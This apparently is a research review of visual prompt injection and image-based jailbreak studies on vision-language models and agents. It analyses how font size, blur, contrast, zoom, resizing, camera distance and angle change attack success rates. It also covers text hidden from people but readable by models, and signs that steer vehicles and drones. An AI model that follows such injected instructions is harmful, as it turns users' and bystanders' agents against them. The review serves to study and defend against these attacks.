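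The image contained no text, so only compliance changed. Some of the gap between typed and drawn requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be unrelated to text in images. How much is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues used a later Claude model and different requests. They also found that the effect depends on the wording. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image significantly lowered the attack success rate for two of four encoded versions of the same requests. It raised the rate by 10 points for another, though that increase could be chance.

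A fairer baseline for a request drawn as an image would be the same request typed out, with a blank image attached. If the drawn version still has a lower ASR, the difference comes from putting the words in the image.

### Text that is legible but not refused

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the case where the simple division into unread and refused attacks is most misleading. The study rendered 770 harmful requests as images at nine resolutions and measured transcription accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Both were near zero at very low resolution. At middling resolutions, the models could read most of the text but refused much less often than they did when the requests were typed. Refusals returned when the text was sharp.

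Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the typed requests, but its attack success rate (ASR) reached 42.9% for requests drawn as images at a resolution where it transcribed 92% of the characters correctly. Since P(read) can't exceed 1, P(comply | read) was at least 42.9%. An estimate of compliance from typed requests or sharp images would have been badly wrong.

This is the same Claude model that complied with 46.6% of typed requests and at most 21.6% of drawn ones in the tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The studies used different requests and judges, and Song and colleagues report the highest ASR among nine resolutions, which makes drawn text look somewhat more effective than it typically is. The wording of the requests probably matters most. Song and colleagues used the same role-play template for all their main requests. When they removed it, the ASR for ByteDance's Doubao fell from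 47.1% to 9.2% at medium resolution, still above the 3.5% for sharp images and 0% for typed text. Whether drawing a request helps an attacker therefore depends on the request as well as the model.

The font-size results contain at most a trace of this pattern, in Claude's small and possibly accidental peak at 10 pixels.

Song and colleagues propose an explanation they call cognitive overload, in which deciphering poor text uses up processing that would otherwise go to checking for harm. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity on typed text, then applied them to drawn text. The classifiers detected harm in the model's early layers when the images were sharp, but only in later layers when they were degraded. Padding the degraded images until they used as many tokens as the sharp ones made little difference to the attack success rate, which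 suggests the number of tokens isn't the cause.

These tests support the idea that the model is slower to recognise harm, but they don't show that it runs short of any resource, as "overload" implies. Safety training may have included few blurry requests, leaving the model less cautious with unclear text.

A separate OCR program is also a poor test of whether a VLM can read the text in an image. On the same images, the program recovered 67.7% of the characters, while the ten models recovered between 77.7% and 98.1% at the resolutions where attacks on them worked best.

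### Embedding distance

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a cheap way to estimate whether a VLM will read an image as the intended text. They used embedding models, which turn an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar content gets similar vectors. If v is the vector for an image I and t the vector for the text p drawn in it, the embedding distance is

d(p, I) = ‖ v/‖v‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖,

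where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing by the length makes both vectors one unit long, and d is the straight-line distance between their tips. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation r between average distance and ASR across the twelve font sizes. A value of −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Across the four VLMs, r ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for a second embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. They conclude that embedding distance reliably predicts attack success.

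Most of that correlation comes from the two smallest font sizes, 6 and 8 pixels. The table gives r for all twelve sizes and without those two, recalculated from the published averages.

| Model attacked | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10 pixels and above | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10 pixels and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 | −0.84 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 | −0.81 | +0.46 |
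| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 |

With only ten points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only Claude's +0.80 meets this threshold, and it has the wrong sign, since it would mean that attacks work better when the image is further from its text. I wouldn't read much into it, because it drops to +0.40 if the 10-pixel row is also removed.

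Qwen's correlations are closer to what the researchers claim, and its ASR may really rise slightly with size. Leaving out rows also narrows the range of distances, which tends to weaken any correlation. But 58% of JinaCLIP's total drop in distance happens between 10 and 28 pixels, where the ASR of the other three models is flat. Across font sizes, the distance therefore mainly separates unreadable text from readable text.

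The correlations also rest on only twelve averages, each over 1,000 prompts, so they can't show whether a single image's distance from its text predicts how a model will respond. The averages by attack method suggest that it often won't. Images of prompts from GPTFuzz, the other automatic rewriting method, were closest to their text, with an average distance of 1.07, but none succeeded on GPT-4o. Images of TAP prompts were further away, at 1.12, and 38.4% succeeded. The distance may partly reflect how well a model can read an image, but it doesn't measure whether the model will refuse.

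The distance between an image and its text also correlates strongly with attack success rate (ASR) across the visual transformations, with r between −0.72 and −0.89 for JinaCLIP. However, ranking conditions by distance puts some in the wrong order. Moderate blur produces a larger distance than a 30° rotation (1.162 against 1.150), yet the rotation halves Mistral's ASR and the blur barely changes it.

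### Fifty failed attacks, before and after

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) directly examined why attacks fail in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. They made small changes to the pixels of degraded images so that embedding models placed each image closer to its text, then compared the VLMs' responses before and after. The results below are for GPT-4o on 50 images with 6-pixel text, and the other failures were calculated by subtraction.

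| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports that it can't read the text | 35 | 10 |
| Refusal | 10 | 28 |
| Other failure, such as a misreading | 5 | 11 |
| Successful attack | 0 | 1 |

The changes made much of the text readable, but GPT-4o refused 28 of the 29 altered requests that it clearly either refused or answered. The attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 0% to 2%, so ASR alone doesn't reflect the improvement in readability.

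Before the changes, GPT-4o refused ten of the 50 prompts (20%), although the earlier estimate from ASRs was that it could read about 5% of requests at this size. The figures may differ because these 50 prompts aren't a random sample. GPT-4o may also have recognised a few harmful words without being able to read the whole request.

Under heavy blur, Claude's empty responses fell from 39 to 14, and 14 of the 50 attacks succeeded. Balakrishnan and Mendapara treat the empty responses as failures to process the image. This is plausible with blur this heavy, but an empty response could also be a silent refusal. With text rotated by 90°, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and 11 attacks succeeded, so rotation seems to have affected compliance as well as reading.

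Some of these gains may be due to chance. The researchers chose prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images, so the starting ASR of 0% for these two models results from that selection. Some of the unchanged images might have succeeded on a second attempt. The next table compares the number of successes after the changes with the number expected from 50 average prompts, using the ASRs from the full set of 1,000.

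| Condition | GPT-4o, expected | GPT-4o, after changes | Claude, expected | Claude, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel text | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 8-pixel text | 1.8 | 5 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Rotation by 90° | 2.4 | 8 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 1.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Heavy blur | 1.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 14 |

Claude's gain at 8 pixels could have come from simply sending the unaltered images again, but its gain under heavy blur is far too large for that. The numbers expected from a repeat are only a guide, because the selected prompts had worked when typed, which makes them easier than average, but had also failed once as images. The paper doesn't report resending the unaltered images, which would have settled the question.

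Cisco, the networking company where both researchers work, presents the follow-up in a blog post as a step from correlation to causation. To show causation, the study would also need a comparison with random pixel changes of the same strength, to test whether moving closer to the text causes the effect. Mistral's results don't fit a simple causal explanation either. Its ASR rose by 20 points under heavy blur and 14 points with 6-pixel text, but fell in the other three conditions. With blur, noise and low contrast together, it fell from 86% to 74% as refusals rose from one to seven, as would happen if Mistral recognised some requests as harmful only once it could read them clearly.

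## Text on screens: zoom, layout, contrast and resizing

An agent that works from screenshots takes one, chooses an action such as a click, and then takes another to see what happened. The same agent can get quite different screenshots of the same web page on two different computers.

### What the page fixes and what depends on the device

The page's author fixes the words, their colours and their font size in nominal pixels. The user's device sets the width of the window and the light or dark theme, as well as the zoom and pixel density described earlier. The settings that affect the size of the text combine as follows:

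height of capitals = 0.7 × font size × browser zoom × (final image width ÷ screen width in nominal pixels).

If the operator shrinks every screenshot to the same width, pixel density doesn't affect the final text size, because shrinking removes the extra pixels. The table applies the formula to text at a 16-pixel font size in a maximised window. It assumes a final image 1,280 pixels wide, the size Anthropic recommends as a starting point for most uses.

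| Screen width (nominal pixels) | Browser zoom | Width available to the page | Height of capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 67% | 2866 | 5.0 pixels |
| 2560 | 100% | 2560 | 5.6 pixels |
| 1920 | 100% | 1920 | 7.5 pixels |
| 1920 | 150% | 1280 | 11.2 pixels |
| 1280 | 150% | 853 | 16.8 pixels |

The first two rows are in the range where ASR climbed steeply in the sweep from 6 to 28 pixels, and the other three are above that range. So a user who zooms out to fit more on the screen could make an attack fail without knowing it was there.

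Zooming in also leaves less room for the page. Many sites stack their columns or move a sidebar below the main text when the window is narrow. Zooming in would enlarge an attacker's comment in that sidebar, but might also push it below the visible part of the page, so the agent would have to scroll to see it.

Switching from black text on white to white text on black, as a dark theme does, seems to have little effect on attack success by itself. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, inverting the colours of full-contrast text changed each model's ASR by at most 0.6 points. But pale gray text that is almost invisible on a white page could stand out on a black one, unless the dark theme also recolours the text.

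Operators may have more control over the final resizing than they realise. Oversized images are normally shrunk automatically, but according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the API (the interface through which software calls the model) rejects oversized screenshots from the company's computer-use and browser-use tools. The operator's own software has to shrink these screenshots, so the operator can find out exactly what size the model receives.

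These factors matter little to an agent that gets its text from the page's underlying code, such as one using Anthropic's browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. Tiny, faint or distant text may reach such an agent in full.

### Moving, shrinking and fading the text

*Repeat-After-Me* tested position, font size and contrast separately on three commercial models. Each of its 100 tasks paired a document image with an ordinary question about the document. The researchers added a line of text to the image to try to make the model issue a tool call, a command that makes connected software do something. An attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool, rather than just describing the call, and got every detail right.

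By default, the text was at the top of the image, at full contrast and sized to fill one line. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, when one of these settings changed. To lower the contrast, the researchers changed the colour behind the text in steps, from solid black to a shade close to the page's own.

| Rendering | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
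| Default | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Centre of the image | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Left | 1 | 14 | 36 |
| Right | 7 | 6 | 45 |
| 8-pixel font | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| 10-pixel font | 9 | 13 | 76 |
| 12-pixel font | 12 | 34 | 71 |
| 14-pixel font | 19 | 35 | 88 |
| 16-pixel font | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 20-pixel font | 32 | 42 | 65 |
| 24-pixel font | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| Contrast lowered, step 1 | 40 | 40 | 77 |
| Step 2 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
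| Step 3 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| Step 4 | 0 | 7 | 82 |
| Step 5 (close to the page colour) | 0 | 0 | 77 |

The open model Qwen3.6-27B had an ASR of 96% under the default rendering, but the researchers did not include it in these comparisons.

Position is the only factor that clearly matters for all three models. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, an older open model. Its ASR ranged from 35.0% to 68.8% across four positions on a photograph. (The near-zero rates given earlier for LLaVA 1.6 apply only to versions with up to 34 billion parameters.) On a web page, the position of text depends partly on the window's width, so resizing the window could weaken an attack even if the letters stayed the same size.

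Font size affects the models differently. GPT-5.5's ASR levels off at about 16 pixels, while Claude's is still rising well past that size. Gemini's ASR shows no clear trend. Its eight results span 23 points, and with 100 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a spread of more than about 18. Something else may be involved, but it isn't a size threshold. The providers may also have resized the images, giving the models different effective text sizes.

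The default rendering may have an unfair advantage, because the researchers searched for wording that worked at the top of the image and stopped when they found some. If they then redrew that wording elsewhere, it had to succeed a second time, so some loss was likely even if the new rendering was no worse. A separate experiment suggests how large such a loss can be. When the researchers put successful wording on a different document with a different question, the ASR fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini. A fall like Claude's from 47% to 32% at 20 pixels might therefore have little to do with size, but a fall to zero is harder to explain this way.

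Gemini obeyed 77% of the faintest texts, so it must have been able to read at least that many. It would take a transcription test to show whether the other two models failed to read the faintest text or ignored it. At full contrast, the text sat on a black strip that looks like a banner. The strip faded as the contrast was lowered, so Claude and GPT-5.5 may have been responding partly to the banner.

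The researchers also halved the resolution of the images and then enlarged them back to full size, which blurs the letters without making them smaller. ASR fell from 47% to 4% for GPT-5.5, from 47% to 25% for Claude and from 85% to 57% for Gemini. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.5 than for Claude, although Claude had been more sensitive to small fonts, so a model's tolerance for small text is evidently a poor guide to its tolerance for blurred text.

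These were documents supplied with the user's question, whereas a screen agent normally receives screenshots as tool output. The researchers expect the attack to work less well through tool output, because models are trained to give it less authority than the user's message, but they did not test this.

### Attacks on live pages

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 306 cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, a user gives the agent a harmless task, and a pop-up, email or chat message on the screen contains an instruction to do something else, such as upload a private file. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it.

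Claude Sonnet 3.7, controlling a whole computer through screenshots, completed the attacker's task in 16.7% of runs on the BBC site and 46.2% on Messenger, with the other sites in between. The same model in a browser-only agent reached 100% on Amazon and 96.5% on the BBC site. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the defences Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. Those defences may contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the browser agent had the lower rate on Messenger, at 16.7%. The two agents also had different test cases, and the attacker's words were in the page's code, where a browser agent could read them without using the screenshot.

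The closest thing to a test of scrolling compared instructions in the agent's first screenshot, for example in the first email in the inbox, with instructions that appeared later. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to the early instructions and the older Sonnet 3.5 to the late ones, but attack success rates stayed high for both models. So an attacker's text doesn't have to be on the first screen if the user's task eventually leads the agent to it.

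The user's task can matter far more than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of runs when asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when asked to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something fits more naturally into a task that already involves writing messages.

VPI-Bench examines timing, defences and the match between the two tasks, but not resolution, browser zoom or theme. An operator therefore can't determine from its results whether an agent that did badly would have done better on a larger monitor, or whether one that did well merely had trouble reading the pop-ups. The rendering tests in *Repeat-After-Me* vary the text but use still images of documents. To measure the effects of rendering on live pages, an operator would have to run the same pages at several window sizes and zoom levels.

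### Hiding the text from people

Cao and colleagues did not try to hide the instructions. They say people would usually notice them easily, and they assume nobody is watching the agent. An attacker who expects someone to look at the screen would prefer text that only the model can read.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that reduces the attacker's success in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. They printed instructions on everyday photographs and sent each image five times to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with no typed question. With large text in bright purple, eight of their twelve wordings worked at least 90% of the time. They then shrank the text for those eight. The font scales below are settings in the drawing software and don't correspond to fixed pixel sizes.

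| Font scale | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1.0% |
| 0.20 | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 26.8% |
| 0.30 | 37.9% |

The threshold below which the attack becomes unreliable, if there is one, is probably higher than the value of about 0.3 that Nagaraja and colleagues report. An attack that works 38% of the time isn't reliable, and the attack success rate was still rising when the sweep ended.

The next test used text coloured to resemble its background. The more closely the text matched, the less often the model followed its instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 10% when the letters matched the background pixel by pixel, at most 25% when each letter matched its surroundings, and up to 64% when the whole text was a single colour. Wording also contributed to the 64%, since a simpler wording in the same colour and position gave an ASR of 41%.

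Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found the same pattern by varying the limit on how much any pixel could change. A 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model had to identify a pet's breed from four choices, with text on the photograph naming a wrong one. When pixels could change by about 3% of the brightness range, the model gave the attacker's answer in at most 37.6% of cases. At about 13%, the figure rose to 76.6%.

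Neither study asked people to read the images. Both describe their text as hard to notice, based on the researchers' own judgement of examples. A limit on pixel changes is a weak substitute for testing with readers, because the same small change may be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on gravel. Visibility also depends on the screen, since someone with a bright monitor may see text that another person misses. The experiments show how far ASR drops when text is fainter, but they don't measure how much less often people notice it.

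### When people and models read different words

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) did include human readers. The researchers made 300 images in which two texts of equal length occupy the same space, one in thin sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six models transcribed them at two sizes. The texts contained no attack, so this tests only legibility. The table shows how often people and models transcribed each text perfectly, with the range across models and prompts.

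| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512×512 | Outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512×512 | Shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64×64 | Outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64×64 | Shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At full size, people could read both texts, but the models could read only the outlines, even when the prompt mentioned both texts and gave their locations. Once the image was small, the models read the shading almost perfectly. Shrinking, like blur, removes thin lines and leaves broad patterns. The models can evidently read soft shading and fail only when sharp outlines are also present. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models then prioritize fine detail.

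Resizing can change which words a model finds in an image, as well as how clearly it reads them. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this with text that a model reads only after the image is shrunk. They tested 300 images, each 512 pixels wide, on four commercial models, and counted an attempt as a success if the model failed to report the text at full size but reported it after shrinking. The average success rate was 58.75% when the image was shrunk to 64 pixels wide, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

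The attack's highest success rate requires an eightfold reduction, which is more than screen agents normally apply. A 4K screenshot resized to 1280×720 shrinks threefold, so a 512-pixel picture on the page ends up about 171 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra's "low" detail setting would reduce the same picture to about 137 pixels on an ordinary 1920×1080 screen. These results suggest the attack would succeed in 7% to 18% of cases at such sizes, and perhaps less often with the rest of the page around the picture.

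Success here means only that the model reported the words. Zhao and colleagues also put the images on web pages and recorded what two agents did. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of runs but took an action that served the attacker in 12 of 300 runs (4.00%), compared with 7 runs in the baseline condition. The agent running on GPT-4o took such an action in 11 runs, compared with 5 in the baseline condition. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

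Zhao and colleagues count text as hidden if a model doesn't report it at full size, and they don't claim that people can't see it. The shaded letters in the other study would have met this criterion, even though almost everyone who looked could read them easily.

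## Text seen by a camera: distance, angle, light and motion

When a camera photographs a printed sign, distance, angle, light and movement affect the text that reaches the model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured such conditions one at a time. They used two simulators and then a small ground vehicle that sends camera images to a server, where a VLM chooses the vehicle's next move.

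The attack is a short printed instruction to give the attacker's answer instead of doing the user's task. It is usually printed on a paper bag and has to work without the attacker knowing what the user has asked. The researchers chose wording that another VLM could transcribe reliably from test images, so the results apply to text that was already easy to read.

An attempt counted as a success if the model's output contained the attacker's word, even if the model quoted the sign and then ignored it. The paper's example, "stop", is also one of the vehicle's ordinary driving commands, and the paper does not report how often the word appeared without the sign. Changes in the success rate between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

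With large text facing the camera, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of attempts in most of the simulator tests, which covered ten models. The clearest exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it is worse at reading text in images. In the main test on the vehicle, the attack succeeded against six models, all from 2024, in 80% to 98% of attempts.

### Distance, blur and darkness

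The table shows the ASR on the vehicle, in percent, as the sign moved further away. The last row shows how clear the text looked to ten volunteers, on a scale from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 82 | 70 | 36 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98 | 96 | 77 | 69 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 98 | 89 | 71 | 28 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96 | 96 | 85 | 53 | 31 |
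| Gemini 1 Flash | 92 | 89 | 76 | 59 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81 | 67 | 50 | 36 | 5 |
| People's clarity rating | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Moving the camera from 1 m to 2 m halves the height of the letters in the image, but the attack success rate (ASR) falls by at most three points for five of the six models. ASR falls by 22 to 48 points between 4 m and 5 m, even though the letters shrink by only a fifth. This looks like the threshold in the font-size tests.

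The paper gives neither the height of the letters nor the camera's resolution, so the 5 m distance can't be converted into an effective text size. By the pinhole formula, letters twice as tall would appear the same size in the image at 10 m as these do at 5 m. As a vehicle drives towards the sign, its camera also records the sign from shorter distances, so an attack that fails at 5 m may succeed a few seconds later.

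In the simulators, Ling and colleagues reduced the share of the image that the bag or other object covered from 13% to 9%, 5% and 3%. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so going from 13% to 3% is like moving about 2.1 times as far away. GPT-4o's ASR fell from 92% to 8% in the outdoor simulator and from 98% to 38% in the indoor one.

The paper concludes that the attack works well in most cases when the object covers more than 5% of the image. That holds indoors, but outdoors the attack success rate was already below 30% for three of the six models when the object covered 9%. Shrinking the object from 13% to 9% of the image is like moving only 20% further away, but it cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 72% to 22%. People rated the text as fully clear at both sizes.

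To test blur, the researchers drove the vehicle over surfaces that shook the camera increasingly hard, from smooth indoor floors to brick or stone to uneven grass. They tested lighting at 11 am, 6 pm and 9 pm. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Smooth floor | Brick or stone | Grass | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 78 | 30 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
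| GPT-4-turbo | 97 | 81 | 55 | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 75 | 39 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 99 | 82 | 55 | 98 | 93 | 91 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 95 | 80 | 43 | 98 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 67 | 64 | 25 | 61 | 62 | 55 |
| People's clarity rating | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Every model's ASR is more than 40 points lower on rough ground. Some of that drop could come from the surroundings, since the smooth floor was indoors and the grass was outdoors. The paper also doesn't measure the blur in pixels, so these results can't be compared with those for Gaussian blur in the controlled tests.

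*Extended to Reality* (2026) tested text in virtual 3D scenes and added synthetic motion blur to the images. The attack success rate was lower than in clean images, but it stayed at 55.4% to 56.6% when a planning model had chosen where to put the text. With simpler ways of choosing the position, it was 37.6% to 43.4%.

Darkness had much less effect on the vehicle. The largest loss between day and night was 11 points, for Gemini 1 Flash. The camera may have compensated with a longer exposure. Halving the contrast of black text on white also did little harm in controlled tests. But a longer exposure would make motion blur worse, so a vehicle on rough ground at night could do much worse than either result suggests. Ling and colleagues did not test conditions in combination.

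Small differences in these tables mean little. Llama's ASR ranged from 60% to 81% across tests with the sign under conditions that seem equally favourable, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts each rate covers. No model exceeded 36% at 5 m or 55% on grass, and the rotation tests took place only in the simulators, yet the paper's summary claims more than 80% success on the vehicle under varying distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur.

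### Angle, and where the simulators go wrong

Ling and colleagues tested the same four viewing angles in both simulators and on the vehicle. Each cell below gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the outdoor simulator, the indoor simulator and the vehicle, in that order.

| Model | 0° (face-on) | 20° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 / 98 / 93 | 92 / 98 / 90 | 74 / 88 / 69 | 61 / 76 / 12 |
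| GPT-4-turbo | 98 / 98 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 97 | 66 / 85 / 78 | 57 / 75 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 / 98 / 98 | 61 / 94 / 97 | 23 / 65 / 70 | 18 / 32 / 31 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98 / 98 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 99 | 71 / 73 / 71 | 52 / 65 / 9 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88 / 98 / 95 | 76 / 98 / 94 | 63 / 72 / 82 | 52 / 63 / 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91 / 93 / 67 | 82 / 86 / 67 | 36 / 52 / 53 | 5 / 12 / 3 |

Up to 20°, results in simulation and on the real vehicle roughly agree for most models. At 45°, the average attack success rate (ASR) over the six models is 70.5% on the vehicle, close to the 72.5% in the indoor simulator and above the 55.5% in the outdoor one. At 60°, it is 14.7% on the vehicle but 40.8% and 53.8% in the simulators. This gap comes from the two GPT and two Gemini models, since Claude and Llama already had low ASRs at 60° in simulation.

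The paper's conclusion that the attack remains highly robust to viewpoint in the real world is fair at 45° but not at 60°, where even the most vulnerable model followed the sign's instruction in only 31% of attempts. The simulators overestimated GPT-4o's attack success rate at 60° by 49 and 64 points.

Narrower letters probably can't explain the collapse. Turning a sign by 60° halves the width of its letters but not their height. Moving it from 1 m to 2 m halves both, and that lowered GPT-4o's rate by only two points. The paper doesn't give the distance in the angle test, but GPT-4o's face-on rate of 93% matches its results at 1 m to 2 m. Even at 2 m, a sign turned by 60° would have letters as wide as those on a face-on sign at 4 m, and twice as tall. GPT-4o still followed the sign's text 70% of the time at 4 m.

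Something besides letter size must therefore differ between the vehicle and the simulators. The study didn't test other explanations, so these are guesses. Paper can reflect light at a shallow angle, and a real bag has folds that hide parts of letters, while a simulated one may be smooth. The camera might also have been out of focus, or the software might have compressed its images before sending them. The tasks may have differed too, because the vehicle was navigating, while the outdoor simulator's face-on rates almost exactly match the paper's results for answering questions.

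### Clear to people, less effective on models

The volunteers' clarity ratings don't match the attack's success very closely. In the simulators, they rated text rotated by 45° as fully clear, but the ASR fell by 33 to 59 points for every model. On the vehicle at night, they found the text noticeably less clear, but the ASR hardly changed. The table compares their ratings with GPT-4o's ASR.

| Condition | People's clarity rating | GPT-4o's ASR |
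|---|---|---|
| Text rotated by 45°, simulators | 5 | 43% outdoors, 65% indoors |
| Night, vehicle | 3 | 95% |
| 4 m away, vehicle | 3 | 70% |
| Viewed from 60°, vehicle | 3 | 12% |
| 5 m away, vehicle | 2 | 36% |
| Grass, vehicle | 2 | 30% |

A rating of 3 corresponds to attack success rates of 95%, 70% and 12%. Someone inspecting a site by eye could therefore dismiss a sign that works well in the dark and worry about a crooked one that usually fails.

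Legibility probably differs between people and models here, but neither column measures it directly. The volunteers judged how clear the text looked and did not transcribe it, and the models' results also depend on whether they follow the text they read. Ling and colleagues attribute the fall at 45° to the models' limited ability to read rotated text. That is plausible, but a model might also read a tilted sign and be less likely to follow it.

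The surface carrying the text matters too. On the vehicle, people always gave the top rating to text on a bag, a book, a screen and a wall poster, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 98% for the bag and 43% for the poster, and Llama's was 60% for the bag and 5% for the screen.

Pasting text into an image digitally can hide differences between surfaces. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, overlaid harmful instructions on pictures from simulated homes. The attack success rate was between 73.6% and 75.2% whether the text appeared on a wall, a table, the ground or the camera lens. An OCR program could read about 90% or more of the text in all four places, so the test provides little evidence about surfaces that make text harder to read.

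### Newer models, seen through smart glasses

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve VLMs, including several from 2025, on more than 200 photographs taken indoors with Meta's smart glasses. The printed instructions were meant to make an assistant, for example, give the wrong exit direction, overlook stairs or describe a person negatively. The researchers varied distance, lighting and angle. The table shows the ASR in percent for six of the models.

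| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Face-on | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 48.2 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 23.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
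| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

As in the vehicle tests, distance has the largest effect and dim light has little. Turning the sign by 45° also has a small effect, but the study did not test angles as large as 60°, where the success of attacks on the vehicle fell sharply.

Among the newer models, Qwen3-VL-235B is far more vulnerable than GPT-4o at every distance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is close to immune. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash falls only from 40.5% to 29.7% with distance. Chance could easily account for that fall, since most of the published rates are multiples of 1/42, which suggests about 42 photographs per distance. Qwen's fall of 38 points is too large for chance to explain.

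GPT-4o was tested in both studies. With the sign at 2 m, the attack succeeded in 91% of attempts on the vehicle and 4.8% with the glasses. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted success. With the glasses, a wrong exit direction counted only if the model gave it without attributing it to the text in the scene, whereas on the vehicle the attacker's word only had to appear in the output. The instructions, cameras and probably letter sizes also differed, so a "safe distance" from one study can't be applied to another.

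These rates also average over six kinds of attack, and the attacker's goal can affect the success rate much more than moving a few steps closer to the sign. In bright photographs taken within 2 m, Gemini 3 Flash never denied a hazard in response to the text, but it gave a negative description of a person in 92.3% of cases.

### Signs that steer drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on the decisions that drones and cars make. In one test, a drone has to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and a sign on the crowded roof labels it as the right place to land. In a second, a sign tells a driving system to make an unsafe move, such as advancing towards pedestrians. In a third, text on a civilian car makes a tracking drone identify the car as a police car.

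For these three tests, the researchers digitally added the text to images from simulators or real drives. They then tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle facing another vehicle in a hallway. The correct decision was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model's decision was to go. The table shows how often, in percent, the two models gave the attacker's answer with and without the sign. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

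| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
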